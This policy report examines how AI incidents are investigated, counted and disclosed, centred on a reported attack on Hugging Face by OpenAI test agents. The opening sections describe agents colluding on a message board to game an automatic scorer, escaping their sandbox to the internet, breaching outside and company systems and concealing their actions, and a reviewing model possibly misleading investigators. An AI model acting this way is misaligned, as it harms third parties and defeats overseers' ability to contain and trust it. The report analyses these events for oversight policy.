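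That would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents got in using other people's logins, which they had found on the internet. For such cases, a law could require every frontier developer to search its own logs within a day or so of a victim publishing the details of an attack. OpenAI might then have found the connection on 17 July, although the result of a search depends on the quality of the logs and of the details the victim provides.

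### What the two investigations covered

OpenAI's report covers the test environment, warning signs since May, the attack, a second intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and plans. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The report is candid in places, but OpenAI chose what to include.

METR worked under an agreement limited to seven questions:

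1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh investigation. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

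OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied 1,196 more, including some duplicates, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then revised their account substantially. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but learned that it was an agent's name. They would have understood the event much less well if they had been required to publish after the first visit, so a right to request further data may be more useful than extra days on site.

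The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR says it cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled it. Future investigators could have another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts, then compare the results.

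OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR kept the right to say whether the removed material mattered, and declared that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

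### What they found

Both investigations link the attack to a test that included apparently impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up. They shared ways to cheat, and some dropped their objections after another agent told them to go ahead.

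METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, many while recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, whereas METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI agrees that guesses about the scorer kept many agents going. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would address the search for solutions but not the attempts to fool the scorer. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible would address both, and OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of training.

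OpenAI also blames its own safeguards. In this test, it did not use the protections from its public products or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But by August OpenAI had studied the attack for weeks, so the estimate may overstate how well its early July monitors would have done.

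The most useful finding for other companies may be about how staff handled warning signs. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same test, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. After the breakdown in early July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the test resumed on 7 July.

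### What the scope left open

METR's agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. It also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR did not examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

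OpenAI's report is the only available account of some of these points. It describes the missed warnings but does not fully explain why people missed them, and OpenAI was still reviewing its procedures in August. An outside investigator would want to ask the on-call staff what they knew on 27 June, who had authority to stop the test, and whether stopping it would have delayed a deadline.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter is right about the scope but leaves out that OpenAI twice widened METR's access when it had no duty to grant any. The arrangement is weak because another company could refuse access.

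### An ordinary security lapse?

Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures at AI companies came from faults in test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. Much of OpenAI's account supports this. Workloads shared a login, a supposedly isolated test had a route to the internet, and staff let the test continue after an alert.

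One of METR's investigators takes the opposite view from Thallam in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay that calls the attack "a major warning shot". The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so installing the latest updates would not have stopped them. But this doesn't refute Thallam, because good security practice also limits what an intruder can reach after exploiting an unknown flaw. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems and communicate without permission became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, which is stronger evidence against a purely environmental explanation.

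Two experiments could do much to settle the matter. Investigators could run the same model on the same impossible tasks in an environment that met a security standard published before July. If the agents stayed inside, Thallam would be right that ordinary precautions were enough. They could also rebuild the faulty environment, with imitations of the outside systems, and compare the model with earlier versions and with other companies' models. If break-outs became more frequent with training, the model would be part of the cause, and securing one test environment would leave the same hazard wherever else the company used the model.

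Neither investigation did this. METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it is also evidence, so a preservation rule should let investigators run it under supervision.

In a related test, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The setting therefore matters a great deal, but the remaining risk may not be small. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise break out, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and in July a single agent set up the message board that about 1,200 used.

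Reports are still worth having despite the disagreement, and Thallam suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime. But the disagreement affects what should follow an investigation. If ordinary precautions would have been enough, a regulator could enforce existing security standards. If not, the regulator would also need evidence about how a model behaves before the company uses it widely.

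### Who should investigate

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation, even when a developer has to report an incident. Aviation, public boards and insurance offer ways to organise such investigations, and a government could combine them.

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, governs investigations of aircraft accidents. It makes preventing accidents their sole objective and separates them from proceedings to assign blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft may take part. Under equivalent rules for AI, Australia would have led the investigation of the breach of its Medicare statistics portal,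 and American investigators would have helped obtain OpenAI's records.

The rule itself costs little, though each country needs investigators who can apply it. The bigger drawback may be for victims, if protecting testimony makes their cases harder to prove. Victims' lawyers and prosecutors would therefore be the most likely to oppose the rule. As with voluntary reports, the law could protect the testimony but not the logs.

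The United States applies the aviation rule through the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a standing public body. The board can compel evidence but cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. Manufacturers supply technical experts to its investigations, but the board sets the scope and writes the report. METR had similar help from OpenAI's staff but did not have that control.

Congress gave the NTSB, which covers several kinds of transport, about $140 million for 2024. A board for AI could be far smaller. If it employed 40 people at $250,000 each and ran ten investigations a year, each using as much computing as METR's, it would cost about $14 million. Developers would probably resist handing over unreleased models and trade secrets, and officials who favor light regulation might object to a new agency with the power to compel evidence.

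Such a body can easily disappear, as an earlier board for cybersecurity did. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with part-time members from government and industry and no power to compel evidence. In 2024 it published a report severely criticizing Microsoft's security. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that a proposed bill would create a new board covering both fields. A board set up by statute would be harder to abolish, but it would also need a secure budget and the power to demand records.

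*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, a company owned by the firms it insures. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. The paper argues against relying on lawsuits because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation.

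AI developers that belonged to a shared insurer would fund it through premiums and the capital needed to cover large claims, so taxpayers would pay little unless a catastrophe exceeded the fund. Because all members would help pay for future accidents, each would have a reason to find out what caused earlier ones. But they would also all want to keep damaging findings from the public. Careful developers might refuse to subsidise careless ones, and any developer might object to competitors studying its failures. The insurer would work better alongside a public board than in place of one.

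### Checking the fixes

After the July breakdown, OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing. Within about a day, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. The fixes addressed the routes agents had already used but did not stop them from looking for others. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. Here, that would have meant checking whether agents could find another way out.

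OpenAI's later promises vary in how easily an outsider could check them. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. An inspector could trigger a test alert and time the response. OpenAI also requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. An inspector could check this against a list of recent runs. Verifying its promise to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions would be much harder and would require repeated tests with new scenarios.

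GovAI wants regulators to require a plan for fixing each failure and then follow up. In a simple version, each recommendation would have a deadline and a way to check that it was completed, and the developer would publish its reason for rejecting any recommendation.

### Telling other developers

The main private channel is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Forum, the companies in the pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security. This probably makes companies more willing to share, since a competitor may not use a warning to improve its products.

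The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements but gives no example an outsider could check. Hugging Face, which would have benefited from a warning about the agents' behaviour in May, is not among the six companies. The Forum plans to admit more frontier developers and explore sharing with governments, but a warning about rogue agents also needs to reach the companies they might attack.

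The Forum prefers to keep near misses in voluntary channels, and argues that sharing information there should not trigger a duty to report it. That would protect candour, but the Forum's members are the companies that a wider duty would burden. A regulator could protect what a company shares in these channels without exempting the event itself from reporting, as with the engineer's note about the hospital server.

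California will publish much less detail. The state's yearly anonymised summaries, due from 1 January 2027, will give only aggregated information and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They may eventually show whether incidents are becoming more common, but engineers cannot learn from a total which safeguard failed. The Hugging Face attack may not be included, because it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

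The federal guidance comes closer to what engineers need. Its ten practices include collecting and keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports. But because it is voluntary, a developer can follow the practices on evidence and ignore those on publication.

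A short public account of each investigated incident would fill much of the gap. An account of the Hugging Face attack could recommend that other developers remove impossible tasks from tests or let agents decline them, monitor internal tests as closely as public products, and give on-call staff clear authority to stop a run. They could act on that advice without seeing OpenAI's code or knowing how to repeat the attack.

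## Estimating risk from incomplete incident data

An account of one incident can help engineers fix a fault, but it doesn't show how often such faults occur or whether they are becoming more common. Regulators need counts for that, and most counts of AI incidents come from public collections that rely heavily on the press. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why such a count might rise: the systems may do more harm per use, people may use them more, or journalists and users may report a larger share of what goes wrong. The count alone cannot show which of these happened.

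### The public collections

Under its editorial guide, the AI Incident Database collects specific events involving a harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. Further reports about the same event go under its existing entry. By mid-November 2026 the database had reached incident number 1828. Four of the five reports then on its front page were statements by organisations involved, such as a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall, and the fifth was a news story. Over its whole history, however, the database has drawn mainly on the press.

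The database's contents also depend on what the editors choose to look for. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. After noticing AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through local news for earlier cases. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. These entries preserve cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but they don't show whether AI does more harm in Kosovo than elsewhere.

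Additions like these also change the totals for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, using the database, that incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but someone who repeats the calculation later may get a different figure.

AIAAIC, a second crowdsourced collection, covers controversies as well as incidents. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires that an event "becomes public", so it excludes any event a company keeps secret.

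The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software collects its entries. It held about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the roughly 1,000 events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

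That total is hard to interpret. Each entry counts once, whatever it describes. On 2 December the monitor's hazards included Elon Musk warning that AI could cause human extinction and the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is also a single entry, but it covers more than 300 reported cases in July of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions. The software stops adding articles to an event after four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events, so a long-running story can count several times. The OECD's description of the monitor also gives two different daily averages, about 10 entries and about 30.

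The OECD also tracks incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. Using a share corrects for growing interest in AI, but the share would also fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' profits.

The fourth collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it uses language models to classify 1,600 of these incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. A rise that appears in both the tracker and the database is therefore only one piece of evidence.

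Severity is hard to judge, even for people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well. When classifying incidents by the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Better instructions brought the best model up to the human standard, but the researchers developed and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents. Until a larger test confirms the result, a chart of "severe" incidents over time may partly reflect how the raters interpreted the scale.

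### Comparing the press with mandatory reports

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or deadly, so they are likely to miss technical failures that kill nobody. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to measure this effect, because companies that test them on California's roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year.

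Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.20. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month.

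The period the comparison covers needs checking, because the paper gives it as 85 months but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The paper also counts a scraped bumper the same as a serious crash, so the press might track serious crashes better than these figures suggest. Still, the database would have been almost no help in judging whether collisions were becoming more common. It is better suited to finding out what kinds of failure occur.

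### Dividing by use

Suppose reports about a company's AI agents double in a year, from 100 to 200, while the number of tasks the agents carry out triples, from 10 million to 30 million. The number of reports per million tasks has fallen by a third, from 10 to 6.7. Each task has become safer, even though twice as many people may have been harmed. A business deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the risk per task, while a hospital treating the people harmed needs to know the total.

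An incident rate depends on which measure of use the number of incidents is divided by. If the rate per task fell by a third while the average task became twice as long, the rate per hour of work would have fallen by two-thirds. Hours may be the better measure for agents that work unsupervised, since a longer task gives them more chances to go wrong. Developers hold most of the figures on use, though governments can collect some through surveys.

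Researchers without access to usage data can look for incidents in public posts instead. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X (formerly Twitter) for screenshots and shared chats showing AI systems "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers did not intend. From more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Incidents per post therefore nearly tripled, which is evidence that more discussion alone does not explain the rise.

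But the number of posts reflects how much attention agents get, not how much people use them. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, the rate of incidents per task did not rise. The study does establish that behaviour previously seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use, since this requires only genuine examples, not a count of all tasks.

The trend in an incident rate can be uncertain even with a good denominator. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per million self-driven miles in California declined between December 2020 and November 2024, and they conclude that growth in driving rather than worsening safety explains the number of incidents. However, if the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least this strong about 27 per cent of the time, so the data are also consistent with a constant rate.

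A rate is also misleading if the share of incidents that people report changes. In the example of the AI agents, suppose people reported half of all incidents in the first year and a quarter in the second. The true number of incidents would have risen from 200 to 800, and the true rate would have risen by a third instead of falling.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Officials can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists of incidents. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

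Suppose companies report 60 incidents in a year, hospitals and police independently record 40, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The companies reported 12 of the 40 incidents that the hospitals and police recorded, or 30 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is 60 divided by 0.3, or 200. The two lists together contain 88 incidents, so another 112 are on neither. Because the estimate depends on just 12 matches, chance alone gives it a wide 95 per cent range of roughly 118 to 265.

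The calculation assumes that an incident on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is rarely true, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, and one report can lead to another, as when a company's disclosure prompts a police inquiry. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes them look more complete than they are and makes the estimated total too low.

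For example, the same lists could come from 340 incidents, 100 serious and 240 minor:

| | True number | Company reports | Hospital and police records | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 44 | 25 | 11 |
| Minor | 240 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The lists are independent within each row, but the totals still give an estimate of 200. The companies reported about 18 per cent of incidents, not 30. Calculating each row separately gives the correct total here, but the estimate of 240 minor incidents depends on a single match, and a second match would have cut it to 120.

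Errors in matching usually push the estimate the other way. If officials fail to recognise that three of the 12 pairs describe the same events, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. Sidhu and colleagues' unsolved question of when repeated failures count as one incident therefore also affects estimates of under-reporting. Asking everyone who reports an event for the date, the product and the place would make matching easier.

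The public collections are poorly suited to this method. The MIT tracker copies its incidents from the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's monitor draws on many of the same newspapers. A regulator would do better to compare company reports with evidence of harm gathered in other ways, such as insurance claims, hospital records or complaints from victims.

### How complete older systems are

Reporting systems in other fields capture anywhere from nearly all incidents to almost none. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft were reported, even though reporting was largely voluntary. A bird strike is easy to recognise, often leaves remains or a dent, and is rarely anyone's fault.

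Medicine is at the other end of the range. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of harmful drug reactions reported with the number found or expected by other means. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. A patient who feels ill after taking a drug may blame the disease, and a busy doctor may not suspect the drug either.

Hospitals are only a little better at reporting their own mistakes. For a report published in 2012, the inspector general of the US health department had reviewers search Medicare patients' records for harm caused by their care, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported it. The hospitals' incident systems had captured 14 per cent of the cases. In most of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event reportable, so protecting them from punishment would not have been enough. Reports from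 other people can help. In an emergency-department study cited by Wei and Heim, healthcare workers identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers found others.

Some AI incidents, like bird strikes on aircraft, are easy to notice. A robotaxi that hits a wall leaves damage, a log and often an insurance claim. Other incidents are more like unsuspected drug side effects. A user who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with the illness that follows. Fifty reports imply about 55 incidents if the reporting system captures 91 per cent of them, but more than 800 if it captures 6 per cent. A regulator should therefore estimate the share of incidents reported for each kind of harm before comparing how often those harms occur.

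*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends mandatory reports of narrowly defined severe AI events and voluntary reports of lesser ones. This would limit the burden on companies, but one kind of report would be much more complete than the other, so officials should not add their counts together. Gailmard and colleagues call such systems "passive" because the agency waits for reports. An occasional active search, like the inspector general's, would show how much the agency was missing.

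### What an absence of incidents can show

If a developer runs an agent through 1,000 independent trials and it never leaves its permitted environment, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no escapes in 1,000 trials is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. When a test finds no escapes, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good estimate of this limit.

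A limit of 0.3 per cent is reassuring for a system that someone uses once a week, but it allows up to 3,000 escapes a day for a system that carries out a million tasks a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without an escape.

The trials also have to be independent, and tests of AI systems often aren't. If the 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and an agent behaves the same way in every repetition, the developer has effectively run only 20 trials, and the limit is about 14 per cent. The trials must also resemble real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

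Missed incidents weaken the evidence further. If monitors notice only 30 per cent of escapes, 1,000 trials with no detected escapes are consistent with a true escape rate of up to about 1 per cent. Usually, nobody knows how many incidents a register missed or how much use it covered.

### When the reporting rules change

A new reporting duty usually raises the number of reported incidents, even if nothing becomes more dangerous. Suppose 200 incidents occur every year and companies voluntarily report 20 per cent of them, or 40. If a new law raises the share to 60 per cent, the count triples to 120. If the law also made companies more careful and cut the true number to 150, officials would still receive 90 reports, more than twice as many as before, and critics could blame the law for an increase in incidents when it had reduced them.

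Better detection has the same effect without any change in the law. Disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked in 2026, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes part of the spike to vulnerabilities becoming easier to find. The flaws may have been in the software for years.

Reporting rules and detection can both distort a count of incidents, as in American crash reporting. In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of impact. Its first summary, covering about ten months, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers, because it had not adjusted them for miles driven and manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. Some receive crash data automatically from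 their cars, while others may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. A company that monitored its cars well could therefore look more dangerous than one that didn't.

Under NHTSA's amended order, in effect since June 2025, companies have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason to report it was that a vehicle needed towing, and minor crashes of self-driving cars count only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The narrower criteria reduce paperwork, but they would also lower the number of reports even if the roads were no safer. To compare the years before and after the change, an analyst should apply the new criteria to the earlier crashes.

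The same problem will arise when New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin in January 2027. Any reports the states receive that year will be an increase from zero. To see whether harm is changing, officials could track an outcome that was already well recorded, such as deaths, or keep comparing company reports with the same independent source. They should also publish the definition in force alongside each year's count.

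### Reading incidents as epidemiologists read outbreaks

Health agencies have long had to act on incomplete counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many infected people never took a test and results arrived late, so governments often relied on broad judgements about whether an outbreak was growing, peaking or declining. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for each type of AI incident, using six phases:

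1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which does not mean that none has happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate stays high.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have reduced their rate and severity.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls keep both low.

Each phase would suggest a response, from watching for early signs to mandatory reporting and audits. To choose a phase, analysts first correct the count for late reports. For example, if only half of incidents usually reach the database within three months, they would double the count of incidents from three months ago. They then divide by a measure of use, adjust for media attention and look for points where the trend changes. Finally, a panel of experts considers the result together with what it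 knows about the technology.

The experts are essential, because the statistics failed when Abraham and colleagues used them alone. For self-driving cars, they assigned each month a phase twice, once from the press database and once from the state's collision reports. The two phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, against 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the press database had no entries for 46 months, but the phases matched in only 13 of the other 39.

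Abraham and colleagues then argue that experts could do better with the same press reports. They identify three main turning points from the reports: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. This history is plausible, but they already had the state's records when they wrote it. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. A regulator can't assume this, because a decline in safety is one of the main things it wants to detect.

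For deepfakes, there are no official records to compare with. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025 and estimated the use of deepfake tools from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for 43 months. The result held when they varied their model's settings. It could still be wrong if popularity on GitHub is a poor measure of use. Many people who make deepfakes use commercial apps instead.

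The adjustment for media attention may also hide some real growth in harm. Abraham and colleagues measure attention by Google searches for "deepfake". Some people search because of a sensational article, but others because a deepfake has harmed someone they know.

Even when the trend is settled, choosing a label can require judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes after March 2022 were endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. Their argument is reasonable, but the two labels call for different policies, and the data were not enough to choose between them. Their evidence on what works is also thin. They credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a large reduction in risk, but they also report that deepfake incidents were rare then, so a handful of cases could have produced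 the effect.

Such labels can spread to the press. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

The phases are still an improvement on raw counts because analysts have to state what they assume about use and reporting. Before a government attaches legal duties to the phases, it could test the method in a field with good mandatory records. Several panels would name a phase for each year from press reports alone. If their answers differed from one another or from the official records, the government would know not to rely on their judgement where no records exist.

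## Requiring developers to register, document and disclose

Incident counts, even carefully corrected ones, cover only what has already gone wrong. Developers have a good deal of information before then, because they test models, assess risks, write security plans and monitor how people use their products. Laws in California, New York and the EU require them to disclose some of this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 relies on disclosure rather than limits on capability, with the aim of building the information that later AI policy will need.

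The two state laws require identical safety frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The table's EU column combines the AI Act with the 2025 Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's duties in more detail for providers that sign the Code.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Company, owners and contacts, renewed every two years | Notice of each systemic-risk model |
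| Safety framework | Published and reviewed yearly | Same | Full version to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Report on each model | Published by release | Same | Full report to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, usually quarterly | Same | No separate regular report |
| Security | Described in the framework | Same | Described to the AI Office |
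| Computing | Not reported | Not reported | Amount used in training |
| Monitoring after release | No regular report | No regular report | Required, with regular updates to the model report |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision in the act | Protected by a separate EU directive |

### What officials learn from each duty

New York's oversight office, DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, a privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to name owners of 50 per cent or more.

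Registration mainly gives officials three people to call and a list to compare with the frontier models on the market. The required information doesn't describe any model, whereas the EU's notices identify individual models. A large developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The safety framework must set out how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does then, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the developer changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This makes the series of versions useful evidence. For example, a company that raised its danger threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one would have to explain the change in public.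 According to Ziosi, the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53 include how detailed frameworks should be.

The model report requires little of smaller frontier developers. They must give their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on its use, most of which a product page would contain. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

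Developers must produce these reports only when they deploy a model, and giving it to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as deployment. A model that stays inside the company therefore never needs one. The quarterly summaries on internal use partly fill this gap, but they need only cover "any assessment" the developer has made, so a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to send. It might then be in breach of its own framework, but officials would have to detect the breach.

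Descriptions of security have a similar limit. A company can state that only a few employees may copy its model weights, and an official can ask how many, but neither the statement nor the answer shows that the access controls work. Information about computing is easier to check against physical facts. For example, 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would together reach the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. An official who knew the size and location of every large cluster could therefore list the companies able to train a frontier model next month, including any that had not registered. Casper and colleagues want developers to document their computing resources, but the state laws do not require it.

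Monitoring after release would supply the usage figures that public incident databases lack. Under the EU Code, providers update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. If those updates included the number of tasks agents carried out, the AI Office could convert a count of incidents into a rate per task. The states do not receive usage figures.

### Whether records make companies more careful

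Casper and colleagues argue that documenting dangers also gives a company a reason to deal with them, if courts and the public can read the records. They call this the "7D effect", short for the duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds. "Discoverable" means that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the document.

Suppose a model has a flaw with a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs its victims $1 billion, and fixing the flaw would cost the company $4 million. If the victims had only a one in five chance of winning in court, because they could not prove what the company knew, the company's expected liability would be $2 million and it would save money by leaving the flaw alone. A written risk assessment might raise the victims' chance to four in five. The expected liability would then be $8 million, and the company would save money by fixing the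 flaw.

But the company has to find the flaw first. If the search costs $1 million, then searching and fixing costs $5 million in total, while not searching leaves the expected liability at $2 million. A rule that covers only dangers a company already knows about therefore gives it a reason not to look for more. The rule also has to require the search, by specifying what the developer must test for, how often and on which versions of the model.

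Experience in other industries is mixed. General Motors met both conditions for the 7D effect, since it had a legal duty to report safety defects and courts could demand its files. But the company responded partly by writing less. In a 2008 presentation it told employees to avoid dozens of words in writing, including "defect" and "deathtrap". An investigation the company later commissioned found that some employees had taken no notes at safety meetings because they believed its lawyers did not want any. In 2014 the American road-safety regulator fined General Motors $35 million for its delay in reporting a faulty ignition switch.

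Disclosure appears to have worked better for drinking water. American suppliers have to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that larger suppliers in Massachusetts, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30 to 44 per cent as a result. Few of those customers could switch supplier, so the suppliers were probably responding to embarrassment or political pressure.

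Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are a better-known example, but later research did not confirm their reported health benefit. A 2003 study credited the grades with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with better data and found no such effect. A record salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

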